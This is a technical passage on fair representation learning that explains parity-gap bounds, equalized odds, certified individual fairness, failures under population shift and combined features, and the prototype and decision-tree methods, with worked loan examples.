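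A bank that only wants accurate predictions will usually stay below the limit. Jovanović and colleagues tested this on the Heritage Health data, with age as the sensitive attribute and features that sorted patients into a finite number of cells. A small neural network trained for accuracy had a parity gap of 26.2 percentage points, below the proved limit of 39.1, which they calculated from a sample. They trained 24 more models of various types on the same features, 12 for accuracy and 12 to be as unfair as possible. All 24 stayed below the limit, but some of the models trained for accuracy were less fair than the original network.

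### Bounds based on information

Finding the lowest balanced error requires guessing a group for each value of Z, and a small mistake in the estimated shares can reverse the guess. McNamara and colleagues therefore offer an alternative based on *conditional entropy*, which measures in bits how uncertain a person's group remains once Z is known. If the groups are equally large, the uncertainty is 1 bit before Z is known. The cleaned features in the table leave 0.989 bits, and the formula then gives a bound of about 0.125, slightly looser than the true limit of 0.1.

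This bound can be very loose when the groups differ in size. If Z contains no information about S, no model trained on Z can have a parity gap, but the formula still gives 1 minus the ratio of the smaller group to the larger one. In the Adult training data used by McNamara and colleagues, 67 percent of people are men, so the bound would be about 0.51 even for features that contain no information about sex.

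*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* gives a bound without this defect. The bound depends on *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S, and falls to zero when the mutual information does. Earlier researchers often justified limiting mutual information by citing the data processing inequality, the theorem that no calculation on Z can add information about S. The paper objects that this theorem alone doesn't establish how large a parity gap a given amount of information permits.

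Luo and colleagues found, however, that bounds of this kind are typically loose, so a builder who relied on them to meet a fixed limit would remove more information than necessary.

### Small differences can hide bad ratios

The 80 percent rule uses the ratio of the approval rates, often called *disparate impact*, and a small statistical distance doesn't guarantee a ratio high enough to pass. If the bank approves only category 3 of the cleaned features, it approves 20 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The difference is only 0.1, but the ratio is 0.67, which fails the rule.

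The ratio can be much worse than that. Suppose a small category contains 1 percent of group A and nobody from group B, while each of the other categories contains almost the same share of both groups. The distance can be as low as 0.01, but a bank with very few loans to give could approve only the people in the small category, and the ratio would be zero.

McNamara and colleagues show that the worst ratio depends on the single most revealing value of Z, even if few people have it. The statistical distance adds up differences across all values, so a rare value contributes little to it.

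How much this matters depends on how selective the decision is, because:

ratio = 1 − parity gap / approval rate of the favoured group

If the features guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 between the two groups' approval rates and the bank approves at least half of the favoured group, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher cannot fall below 0.8. If it approves only 20 percent of the favoured group, the ratio can fall to 0.5. A limit on the gap may therefore be enough for a widely available bank account but not for a job that one applicant in a hundred gets.

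To protect the ratio, the builder has to limit every value of Z separately. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, study a requirement of this type, in which the mix of groups among people who share any one value of Z must stay close to the mix in the population. For two groups of equal size, the 80 percent rule holds for every model if neither group makes up more than about 55.6 percent of the people with any given value. This is harder to verify than a small distance because the builder must also check rare values with few records.

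### Equalized odds needs the outcomes

Features can contain no information about group membership and still lead to unequal error rates. Suppose a representation has two categories, high and low, and each contains half of each group, so the statistical distance between the groups is zero. As before, 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
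| High, would repay | 50 | 40 |
| High, would not repay | 0 | 10 |
| Low, would repay | 10 | 0 |
| Low, would not repay | 40 | 50 |

A bank that approves the high category approves 50 people from each group. But it refuses 10 of the 60 good borrowers in group A and none of the 40 in group B. It also approves 10 of the 60 people in group B who would default and none of the 40 in group A. The two groups' false negative rates therefore differ by about 0.17, as do their false positive rates.

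To limit these differences, the builder must compare people with the same outcome. Madras and colleagues prove that the two differences in error rates add up to no more than the sum of two statistical distances between the groups' representations, one measured among people who would repay and the other among people who would not. In the example, each distance is about 0.17, and the bank's two differences add up to the full limit.

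This makes the builder depend on its users' records, which weakens the separation of duties. The burden also grows with each task. To guarantee equalized odds for ten tasks, a builder would need ten sets of outcomes and would have to keep twenty distances small.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of matching on five tabular datasets and two diagnoses from chest X-rays. They made the groups' outcomes more unequal by removing half of the positive cases from one group. They then trained some encoders to match the groups as a whole and others to match them separately among people with the same outcome.

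On a dataset called Dutch, matching the whole groups reduced the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. Matching within each outcome reduced the equalized odds gap to 0.03 but left a parity gap of 0.27. Matching the whole groups also made predictions much worse. The chance that the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 0.90 to 0.71, but only to 0.89 with matching within each outcome.

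Whole-group matching increased the equalized odds gap in four of the seven cases but reduced it on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks. None of the encoders removed the group information completely, so these results only approximate what the theory describes. Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer whole-group matching. Their conclusion suits medical diagnosis with reliable records, but not a builder who has no outcome data or a regulator who chose parity because the recorded outcomes are biased.

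### Similar people and the two-part certificate

A small statistical distance doesn't protect individuals. An encoder could put two nearly identical applicants in different categories and still give both groups the same distribution. McNamara and colleagues' guarantee of individual fairness doesn't solve this, because it shows only that the bank could find a suitable rule. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that can prove that the model the bank actually uses treats a particular person fairly.

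It divides the proof between the parties:

1. The regulator writes a logical rule that defines when two people are similar. For example, they may have to match in every category except race, and their numerical features may differ only by a set margin.
2. The builder trains an encoder to place similar people close together. During training, an algorithm repeatedly searches for a similar person whose representation is too far away and adjusts the encoder to bring the two closer.
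3. For each applicant, the builder calculates ε, the largest difference in any coordinate between the applicant's representation z and that of any possible similar person. There may be infinitely many such people, so the builder uses mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can cover them all at once.
4. The builder passes z and ε to the data user, who tries to prove that its model makes the same decision everywhere within ε of z.

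Everyone similar to the applicant lies within ε of z, and everyone within ε of z gets the same decision. Together, these two results imply that everyone similar to the applicant gets that decision. The data user doesn't need to know the similarity rule or the applicant's original data.

For example, suppose an applicant's representation is (0.40, 0.70), ε is 0.05, and the bank approves anyone whose two numbers add up to more than 0.95. The lowest total a similar person could have is 0.35 + 0.65 = 1.00, so the bank would approve every similar person. If ε were 0.10, the lowest total would be 0.90 and the proof would fail. The bank might still approve every similar person, because the square around z can include points that no similar person occupies.

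Ruoss and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, using small neural networks as encoders and logistic regression as the data user's model. The table shows their results for a demanding rule that counts two people as similar if their numerical features differ by at most 0.3 standard deviations, even if they differ in certain categories, such as sex or race. The baseline is an encoder trained without the fairness objective. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for people with positive outcomes and the accuracy for people with negative outcomes, so a model that gives everyone the same answer gets 50 percent.

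| Dataset | Certified: baseline | Certified: fair encoder | Balanced accuracy: baseline | Balanced accuracy: fair encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 74.7% | 70.8% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 64.9% | 62.5% |
| Communities and Crime | 6.2% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| German Credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 69.2% | 49.8% |
| Heritage Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 76.1% | 75.5% |

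The Heritage Health result is the most impressive, with 72.6 percentage points more people certified and almost no loss of accuracy. The German Credit result is much less useful because its balanced accuracy of 49.8 percent is no better than that of a model that gives everyone the same decision. Such a model would satisfy any similarity rule. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that treating everybody equally badly is compatible with individual fairness.

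The value of a certificate also depends on the regulator's rule. The method certified everyone in Adult under a simpler rule that treats two people as similar if they differ only in sex. But deleting the sex column would achieve the same thing, and the rule doesn't address proxies such as the "relationship" column.

Similarity between people is harder to define in images, because comparing pixels is of little use, and the exact optimisation is too slow for large networks. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, kept the same division of work but defined similarity with a generative model, which can alter a photograph, for example by making the person's skin paler. Both parties then add random noise to their inputs and combine the results of many runs. This yields proofs for much larger networks, but the proofs hold with high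 probability rather than certainty. The method certified up to 90 percent more people than the baselines.

Unlike the bound on the parity gap, both methods need the data user's cooperation. The user has to attempt the proof for each person, and may have to train its model differently for the proof to succeed. Ruoss and colleagues found that different training made little difference for logistic regression. But with a neural network on the Heritage Health data, they could certify only 34 percent of people after ordinary training. Training the network to give stable decisions under small changes in Z raised this to 70.8 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

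A user who doesn't care about fairness has no reason to accept that drawback, and a hostile user can set a cut-off that separates two similar people whenever their representations differ at all. The builder can prevent this only by giving similar people identical representations.

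## When the guarantee fails: changed populations, new tasks and extra data

The limit on the parity gap applies only to the population in which the builder measured the distance between the groups, and only to decisions based on the features alone. The limits on error rates apply to one set of outcomes at a time. A builder who supplies many customers for years cannot count on any of these conditions. In 2021, Lechner and colleagues therefore called the search for representations that are fair for every task "basically a futile effort". In *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (2022), Lechner and Ben-David revised the theorems and traced earlier claims of success to an assumption, often unstated, that the builder knows which population the decisions will concern.

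### A population on which any model fails

Take any model that approves some people and refuses others. Lechner and colleagues prove that there is a population on which it violates demographic parity as badly as possible:

1. Pick one person the model approves and one it refuses.
2. If both belong to the same group, add anyone from the other group. The model either approves or refuses this person, who therefore forms a mixed pair with one of the first two: one person from each group, one approved and one refused.
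3. Imagine a population in which half the people are like one member of the mixed pair and half are like the other. The model approves everyone in one group and no one in the other, so the parity gap is 1.

A representation can guarantee parity for every population only if it describes everybody identically. If it has more than one value, at least one model that uses it will violate parity in some population.

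This proof applies equally to a model that a bank trains on raw data with a fairness penalty, so it gives no reason to prefer that method to a fair representation. A shared representation is harder to repair, though. A bank can retrain its own model for a new population, but if the builder changes the encoder, every data user has to retrain their models.

The proof also uses an extreme population, with only two kinds of people. Lechner and Ben-David accept that such an unfortunate selection of applicants is unlikely, but they expect almost any change in who applies to affect fairness to some degree. The size of the effect depends on what changes.

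### Group sizes and the people within each group

Demographic parity, as Lechner and Ben-David define it, compares the approval rate in one group with the rate in the other, so the ratio between the groups' sizes doesn't matter. Yet they argue that a builder has the wrong ratio in an example where the training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second.

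In the three-category example, a bank that approves only applicants in category 1 of the cleaned features would approve 40 of 80 applicants from group A and about 15 of 37 from group B, which still leaves a gap of about 0.1 between the groups' approval rates.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, express the same point as a formula. Let π be group B's share of the population, and let r_A and r_B be the two approval rates:

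overall approval rate = r_A + π × (r_B − r_A)

Changing the group sizes changes π, and therefore the overall approval rate, but not the parity gap, |r_B − r_A|. In their example, a model approves 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a drop equal to the parity gap. They use this relationship to train models that remain stable whatever the mix of groups. The statistical distance already gives a representation this kind of stability, because it compares the groups' shares regardless of group size.

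With only 80 and 37 applicants, the gap at a single branch will typically differ from 0.1 by about 0.1 through chance alone, so an auditor who found a gap of 0.2 could not conclude that anything had changed.

The guarantee fails when the make-up within the groups changes. Suppose the bank opens a branch in another city and attracts different applicants:

| Category | Original: A | Original: B | New branch: A | New branch: B |
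|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The statistical distance rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A bank that still approves only applicants in category 1 now approves 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, although the encoder and the model are unchanged.

The damage has a limit, which follows from the triangle inequality:

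new distance ≤ old distance + shift within group A + shift within group B

Each shift is the statistical distance between a group's old and new shares. Here both are 0.1, so the new distance reaches the limit of 0.3 exactly. A builder can leave a margin for such shifts. For example, if the regulator tolerates a gap of 0.2 and the measured distance is 0.1, the guarantee still holds as long as the two shifts add up to no more than 0.1. Checking this requires a sample of people from the new branch whose group membership is known.

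Lechner and colleagues point out that loan applicants differ between lenders, branches, dates and loan amounts, and that university applicants differ between programmes and years. They find it hard to think of any realistic case in which the population stays the same across tasks. This goes too far, because in the company that Pouget and colleagues imagined, many teams make predictions about the same users, and the builder can measure the distance for exactly those people. The objection is stronger when a credit bureau supplies both a mortgage lender and a payday lender, or when a company team contacts only students.

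Lechner and colleagues agree that parity is achievable when the builder knows the population. Luo and colleagues use more elaborate statistics to guarantee, with a probability the builder chooses, that no model for any task will exceed a set parity gap. But they still assume that later applicants come from the same population as the builder's sample, and they left changes in the features or the sensitive attribute to future work.

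### When repayment rates change

An economic downturn can reduce the share of a group that repays loans, even if the same people keep applying. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study changes in which the share of a group with the positive outcome shifts, but the mix of features among people with the same group and outcome stays the same. In the loan example, those who repay look like earlier repayers in their group, and those who default look like earlier defaulters in their group.

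In the original loan example, the bank approves 80 percent of people who would repay and 20 percent of people who would not. If a share p of a group would repay, the group's approval rate is:

p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × 0.2

If the downturn halves group B's repayment rate from 40 to 20 percent, its approval rate falls from 0.44 to 0.32. Group A's stays at 0.56, so the parity gap doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. The error rates stay at 20 percent in both groups, so the model still satisfies equalized odds exactly.

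Asiaee and Aryan prove that if equalized odds holds before this kind of change, it always holds afterward. A model that separates good borrowers from bad ones in both groups can satisfy parity before and after the change only if both groups' approval rates change by the same amount. In their simulation, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 as the change grew, while the parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2.

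The same reasoning applies to representations. If the mix of features among people with the same group and outcome stays the same, so do the distances that limit differences in error rates. A regulator who expects repayment rates to change therefore has a reason to choose equalized odds, even though the builder then needs outcomes for every task. But Lechner and Ben-David prove that changes in who applies can also make equalized odds fail badly, even if the rule that determines who would repay stays the same.

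To restore parity, Asiaee and Aryan estimate each group's new rate of positive outcomes from unlabelled data, correct the model's scores and choose a separate threshold for each group. They tested the method on the Adult data after altering the share of high earners in each group:

| New shares of high earners in the two groups | Parity gap: unadjusted | Parity gap: adjusted | Accuracy: unadjusted | Accuracy: adjusted |
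|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 0.149 | 0.004 | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| 15% and 40% | 0.189 | 0.013 | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| 8% and 45% | 0.216 | 0.006 | not given | 80.6% |

The unadjusted model had not been trained for parity, so these gaps do not come from the change alone. In the simulation, most of the improvement came from the separate thresholds, which reduced the gap from 0.106 to 0.023 without any correction to the scores. The full method reduced it to 0.020. Enforcing parity also raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

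This repair is difficult to use with a fair representation, mainly because it requires knowing everyone's group at the moment of decision, which the bank was not supposed to know. Either the bureau would have to set the thresholds, and so take part in the bank's decisions, or the bank would have to receive S.

### When a change makes fair features more accurate

A difference between the training data and later cases can also be a reason to hide group membership from the model. If the training data contain a false link between group and outcome, a model that cannot use the link may predict better once it disappears. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, examined when this happens, focusing on accuracy within each group rather than parity.

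They divide the inputs into features that the condition causes and features that the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion belongs to the first kind and skin colour to the second. They call data unbiased if skin colour adds nothing to a prediction based on the lesion. They also assume that ordinary training keeps all features that help prediction and ignores the rest.

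Their argument then has three steps:

1. Hiding the group has an effect only if ordinary training would have kept information about it. That happens only if the information helps on the training data, so those data must be biased.
2. Hiding the group does no harm only if the information doesn't help on the test data, so those data must be unbiased.
3. If the training and test data come from the same population, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once. Hiding the group is then either pointless or harmful to accuracy.

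Fair features can therefore improve accuracy only when the population changes, which is also when the parity guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem is less general than it appears, because its proof assumes that features that hide the group cannot depend on any input the group directly affects. An applicant's income rank within their group is a counterexample. Calculating the rank requires the applicant's group, or an input that reveals it, but the rank itself doesn't reveal the group. If repayment depended only on this rank, the rank would keep everything useful for predicting repayment and remove group information that an ordinary model might have kept, even with identical training and test populations.

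Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans. When the training and test data came from the same source, hiding the group left accuracy about the same or reduced it for both groups, in all eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They then damaged one group's training data by blurring the images of half its sick patients, removing those images, or labelling them healthy, and tested the models on undamaged data.

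Hiding the group clearly improved accuracy for the group whose images were damaged only when the damage was blurring and a model could easily recognise the group from the original images. Where the group was hard to recognise, the method made predictions considerably worse for both groups, perhaps because the features that reveal the group were entangled with those that reveal the disease. Across all three kinds of damage, the ease of recognising the group had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the change in accuracy. These experiments are a warning against using fair features to improve diagnosis, but they do not test whether the features limited the parity gap.

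### Two tasks with different outcomes

Even if the population never changes, equalized odds causes trouble as soon as there is a second task. Lechner and Ben-David prove that no representation can meet all these conditions for two different tasks in the same population:

- every model that anyone could train on the features satisfies equalized odds for the first task;
- every such model also satisfies equalized odds for the second task;
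- the features allow a perfect prediction for each task.

The theorem doesn't apply if the groups have equal success rates in both tasks, or if one outcome is the exact opposite of the other. In the second case, a feature that records only whether someone will repay can serve equally well for predicting repayment and default. The 2021 version omitted this exception.

Suppose a bank wants to know who will repay, and an insurer wants to know who will make no claim. Each group has 100 people:

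| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, no claim | 30 | 20 |
| Would repay, claim | 30 | 20 |
| Would default, no claim | 10 | 15 |
| Would default, claim | 30 | 45 |

Features that allow perfect predictions must reveal both outcomes. Anyone with the features can then use the insurer's perfect rule to grant loans, or the bank's perfect rule to sell insurance. Using the insurer's rule for loans happens to satisfy equalized odds here, because in each group it accepts 50 percent of the people who would repay and 25 percent of those who would default. But using the bank's rule for insurance violates equalized odds, because it accepts 30 of the 40 people in group A who would make no claim (75 percent) and 20 of the 35 in group B (57 percent).

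No other numbers would solve the problem. If both rules satisfied equalized odds for both tasks, the four rows would have to be in the same proportions in each group. The groups would then repay at equal rates, which contradicts the starting assumption that their rates differ.

The theorem depends on requiring the features to protect against every possible user. An insurer that wanted accurate predictions would use its own perfect rule, make no errors and satisfy equalized odds automatically. The theorem also concerns perfect predictions, which real features never allow. Lechner and Ben-David left open how much accuracy two tasks must lose before approximate equalized odds becomes possible for both.

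If two groups would repay at different rates, no change to the features can guarantee *predictive parity*, even for a single task. Predictive parity requires the same fraction of approved people in each group to repay, but a data user can always approve everybody. If 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would repay, the approved people in each group then repay at those rates.

### Guarantees for tasks that the features predict well

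Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, offer a partial answer for builders who don't know the tasks. They consider only an unchanged population and prove approximate guarantees for seven measures: the parity gap, three measures of differences in error rates and three of calibration. The guarantees depend on two numbers:

- α is an upper limit on the statistical distance between the groups. The builder wants it to be small.
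- β is an upper limit on 1 minus the statistical distance between people with positive and negative outcomes. It is small if the features predict the outcome well.

Each of the seven measures is at most a constant times the larger of α and β, where the constant depends on the groups' sizes and success rates. α alone is enough to bound the parity gap. For the other measures, Shen and colleagues calculate the exact worst case with a linear program. Intuitively, features that nearly determine the outcome leave little room to treat people with the same outcome differently, unless the features also reveal the group.

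Both numbers can be zero only if the groups have equal success rates. In the loan example, if a bank approves both groups at the same rate and makes only the 20 unavoidable mistakes, the difference between the groups' false positive rates and the difference between their false negative rates add up to one third. Approximate guarantees can therefore allow large differences.

Shen and colleagues trained an encoder on the Adult data without using income, to simulate an unknown task, and then used its features to predict income:

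| Difference between men and women | Encoder without fairness objective | Fair encoder | Guarantee for fair encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions overall | 0.177 | 0.029 | 0.146 |
| Positive predictions among high earners | 0.096 | 0.038 | 1 |
| Positive predictions among others | 0.108 | 0.010 | 0.526 |

The measured differences fell sharply, but a guarantee of 1 allows a difference of any size. Balanced accuracy in predicting income also fell, from 81.1 to 68.1 percent. The guarantees rely on the best attacker Shen and colleagues trained, a seven-layer network that identified sex with a balanced accuracy of 57.3 percent. A stronger attacker could raise all the guarantees.

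The guarantees were better for images of simple objects in which colour, the sensitive attribute, was unrelated to the other properties. The encoder hid colour almost completely. The features predicted the background with 96.1 percent balanced accuracy, and the guaranteed limit on the difference between colour groups among positive cases was 0.106. They predicted shape with 84.6 percent balanced accuracy, and the limit was 0.336. The measured differences were below 0.01 for both tasks.

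Shen and colleagues argue that the lack of a guarantee for poorly predicted tasks matters less, because people are unlikely to use inaccurate models. That is doubtful in lending, where a weak prediction can still be profitable, and it would not stop a user who wants to discriminate. The division of duties also becomes more complicated, because the linear program needs each group's success rate as well as α, which the builder can supply, and β, which the data user can estimate from its own records. Someone must therefore link outcomes to the sensitive attribute for every new task.

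### Features that are fair alone and unfair together

The guarantees considered so far assume that the data user has only the builder's features. A user who also has other data can get around these guarantees, even if the other data reveal nothing about the group.

Let r be the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. A second feature combines r with the group by *exclusive-or*, an operation that gives 0 if its two inputs match and 1 if they differ. With group A coded as 0 and group B as 1, the second feature is:

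| Coin toss r | Second feature in group A | Second feature in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lechner and Ben-David use an example of eight people to prove that two perfectly fair features can be as unfair as possible in combination. As with the earlier columns for income and rent, neither feature alone reveals anything about a person's group, but together they identify everyone's group.

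Features that are each certified as fair can therefore be unfair in combination. If one data broker sells r and another sells the second feature, both can truthfully certify that their product allows no parity gap. A bank that buys both can approve all of group A and none of group B. A regulator who examined each broker's features separately would find nothing wrong.

Income ranks have a similar weakness. An applicant with a rank of 0.70 could belong to either group. But if that rank corresponds to $52,000 in group A and $41,000 in group B, a bank that also sees the applicant's income on a loan form can identify the group. Income alone would have given only a rough indication, but combining it with the rank reveals the group because the encoder used S to calculate the rank. If an encoder uses only X, a bank that has all of X learns nothing new from the features. But they don't protect anyone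 from that bank either, since it can ignore them and train on X.

To cover a bank's own data, the builder would have to hide the group among people for whom those data are the same:

parity gap ≤ distance in the bank's data + average distance in Z among people with the same bank data

The average is over the people in group A. The builder can reduce only the second term, and only if it knows what data the bank holds. In the coin example, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.

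Extra data can also change how fair a bank's decisions are, even if the bank only wants accuracy. Suppose its model wrongly approves 10 percent of defaulters in each group. If a new feature lets the model recognise the defaulters in group B but not those in group A, the false positive rate falls to zero in group B and stays at 10 percent in group A. If the model had made these errors only in group B, the same feature would have closed the gap between the groups. Lechner and Ben-David prove that a broad class of features can have either effect, depending on the other features in use. Inspecting features one by one and deleting those that look unfair is therefore unreliable.

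A contract could forbid data users from adding anything to the builder's features, but a bank would lose accuracy by leaving out its customers' payment histories. If the regulator allows such additions, it has to examine all the inputs to each model, so the shared representation no longer saves it from auditing every user separately.

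## Categorical representations: prototypes, cells and short codes

To guarantee a limit on the parity gap, a builder has to know the statistical distance between the groups. This distance is easiest to find when the representation has only a few possible values, because the builder can count how many people from each group have each value. The first learned fair representation used categories in this way, and later methods replaced them with the cells of a decision tree or strings of bits.

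### The prototype method

Zemel and colleagues describe a population by K prototypes. Each prototype v_k is an imaginary person with a value in every column of the data. The encoder assigns each real person x to a prototype at random, with higher probabilities for closer ones:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

To calculate the distance d, the encoder squares the difference between the person and the prototype in each column, multiplies the square by that column's weight and adds up the results. The method learns separate weights for each group. In the Adult data, the weight that differed most between the sexes was for "never married", which mattered more for women.

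For example, suppose income is the only column, measured in tens of thousands of dollars with a weight of 1. The two prototypes have incomes of $20,000 and $40,000.

| Applicant | Income | P(prototype 1) | P(prototype 2) | Reconstructed income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $30,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $30,000 | 0.50 |
| A2 | $30,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $30,000 | 0.50 |
| B1 | $24,500 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $22,000 | 0.26 |
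| B2 | $35,500 | 0.1 | 0.9 | $38,000 | 0.74 |

Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

1. **Parity.** L_z compares the groups' average probabilities for each prototype and adds up the absolute differences. Here both groups average 0.5 for both prototypes, so L_z is 0.
2. **Reconstruction.** The method reconstructs each person as an average of the prototypes, weighted by that person's probabilities. L_x is the sum of the squared errors. B1 and B2 are each off by $2,500, so L_x = 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.
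3. **Prediction.** Each prototype has a number w_k between 0 and 1, here 0.2 and 0.8, and a person's score is the average of these numbers with the same weights. L_y is the usual loss for predicted probabilities, −Σ [y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)]. If A1 and B2 repaid and the other two defaulted, L_y is 1.99.

The builder chooses the constants A_z, A_x and A_y, and a standard optimiser adjusts the prototypes, the column weights and the w_k. The third term requires the outcomes Y for one task, and the hypothetical credit bureau in McNamara and colleagues' work did not have them. A builder without outcomes could set A_y to zero and rely on the other two terms.

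### Results on three datasets

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on Adult, on Heritage Health and on German Credit, a set of 1,000 bank customers with age as the sensitive attribute. They compared it with ordinary logistic regression, Kamishima and colleagues' fairness penalty, and Kamiran and Calders' relabelling method. They measured discrimination as the difference between the groups' average scores. For each method, they picked one version with the least discrimination on validation data and another with the highest accuracy minus discrimination.

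The prototype method reduced discrimination to very low levels on all three datasets while keeping accuracy fairly high. Relabelling worked well on Adult but much less well on the larger Health data. The fairness penalty was more reliable than relabelling but performed worse overall than the prototypes. The prototypes' advantage surprised Zemel and colleagues, because their method penalises differences in the representation and affects decisions only indirectly. The prototypes also gave the most consistent scores to people with similar data, probably because the reconstruction term keeps similar people close together.

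On the Adult dataset, the average probability of belonging to any one prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. The statistical distance is half the sum of these differences, so with ten prototypes, for example, it is at most 10 × 0.0027 / 2 = 0.0135. Zemel and colleagues concluded that the representation had "essentially forgotten" the sensitive attribute, but whether that is true depends on what the builder releases.

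### One category or a list of probabilities

The builder can draw one category for each person from the probabilities and release only that category, or release the probabilities themselves as a list of K numbers per person. The parity term has a different effect in each case.

If the builder releases one category per person, on average half of each group in the example will be in each category. The statistical distance between the groups is then zero, so any model a data user trains on the categories will satisfy parity.

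If it releases the probabilities, the bank sees (0.5, 0.5) for everyone in group A, and (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) for everyone in group B. A rule that approves people with either probability above 0.8 will approve all of group B and none of group A. The parity gap is 1, although L_z is still zero.

Equal average probabilities across groups guarantee equal average scores only for linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of the probabilities. Zemel and colleagues state that their parity result follows from this linear form. But even a linear model can violate parity once the bank applies a cut-off. In the example, both groups have an average score of 0.5, yet a bank that approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5 approves all of group A and half of group B. To preserve parity, it would have to approve each person at random with a probability equal to their score.

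The experiments could not reveal this weakness. To check for leakage, Zemel and colleagues trained a linear model to predict S from the probabilities. When both groups have the same average probabilities, such a model cannot score better on their measure than guessing that everyone belongs to the larger group. They also used the probabilities and a linear model to test the features on a second task. Their claim that the representation can make any classification algorithm fair is therefore justified for a single drawn category, but not for the list of probabilities.

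When categories are drawn at random, A1 and A2 may end up in different ones despite having identical data, and the bank can no longer distinguish a typical member of a category from a borderline one. The builder must draw only once per person and give every data user the same result. With two independent draws, the categories would match for 50 percent of group A and for 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of group B. Two firms that pooled their data could then create a gap of 0.32 between the groups.

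### Decision-tree cells

A decision tree avoids the random draw. It divides people by a series of questions, such as whether they are older than 24, and puts everyone with the same answers in the same cell. In FARE, the method of Jovanović and colleagues, the builder trains the tree on X, S and Y, then replaces each person's data with their cell's median for each numerical column and its most common value for each categorical one. Encoding a new applicant requires only X.

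An ordinary tree chooses questions that separate people with different outcomes. It measures how mixed a cell is by its *Gini impurity*, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people with a positive outcome. The impurity is 0 if everyone has the same outcome and 0.5 if the cell is evenly split. FARE also rewards cells in which the groups are evenly mixed, by minimising:

(1 − γ) × impurity of outcomes + γ × (0.5 − impurity of groups)

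Suppose that in one possible cell 80 percent of people would repay and the two groups are equally represented. In another, 90 percent would repay but 80 percent belong to group A. With γ = 0, the second cell ranks higher under the tree's criterion, with an impurity of 0.18 against 0.32. With γ = 0.5, the first ranks higher, at 0.16 against 0.18.

The cells are easy to inspect. One tree trained on US census data had only six, one of which contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. A model trained on these cells predicted income with 75.1 percent accuracy and a parity gap of 0.005.

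### Counting people to get a certificate

To find the best guess at the group from a neural network's continuous outputs, the builder would have to estimate how common each group is at every point in space. With a finite number of cells, it can count. Jovanović and colleagues use three samples:

1. In the training sample, the builder counts each group's share of the population and allows for sampling error.
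2. In a second sample, which it did not use to train the tree, it counts the groups in each cell. For each group it then calculates the highest share of the cell that is compatible with the count.
3. In a third sample, it counts how many people are in each cell. It uses these numbers to average the results of step 2 over all cells, with another allowance for sampling error.

This gives an upper limit, S*, on the balanced accuracy of any guess at the group. The certificate is 2 × S* − 1, and no model trained on the cells can have a larger parity gap. The three allowances together have at most a 5 percent chance of failing. The calculation makes no assumption about how the data are distributed.

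The three-category example shows roughly how many people the builder needs. The true distance for the cleaned features is 0.1. Suppose the groups are equally large and every count matches the population exactly. The certificate is then about 0.18 with 10,000 people in each sample and about 0.11 with a million. Jovanović and colleagues likewise got tighter certificates for the whole United States than for California alone.

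They excluded Zemel and colleagues' method from their definition because it assigns people at random. But the three steps only require a sample of people with known groups and released categories, so a builder who draws one category at random for each person could also use them. The steps would not work for the list of probabilities, because that list can be different for every person.

The most accurate FARE features reduced accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points compared with the raw data. Training FARE on the California data took three seconds without a graphics processor, while four neural methods took between 19 and 57 minutes. Jovanović and colleagues also adapted the certificate to equalized odds by running it separately on people with positive and negative outcomes. On the Heritage Health data, those certificates became much looser as accuracy rose.

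Builders who don't use categories can also get a high-probability guarantee, but it depends on an assumption that counting doesn't need. The method of Luo and colleagues trains an adversary on one part of the data, tests it on another, and returns "No Solution Found" if the features fail. They report tighter limits than FARE's. The proof assumes that the adversary is the best possible one, but training only approximates it. If a data user found a better adversary, the gap could exceed the limit.

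### How many cells

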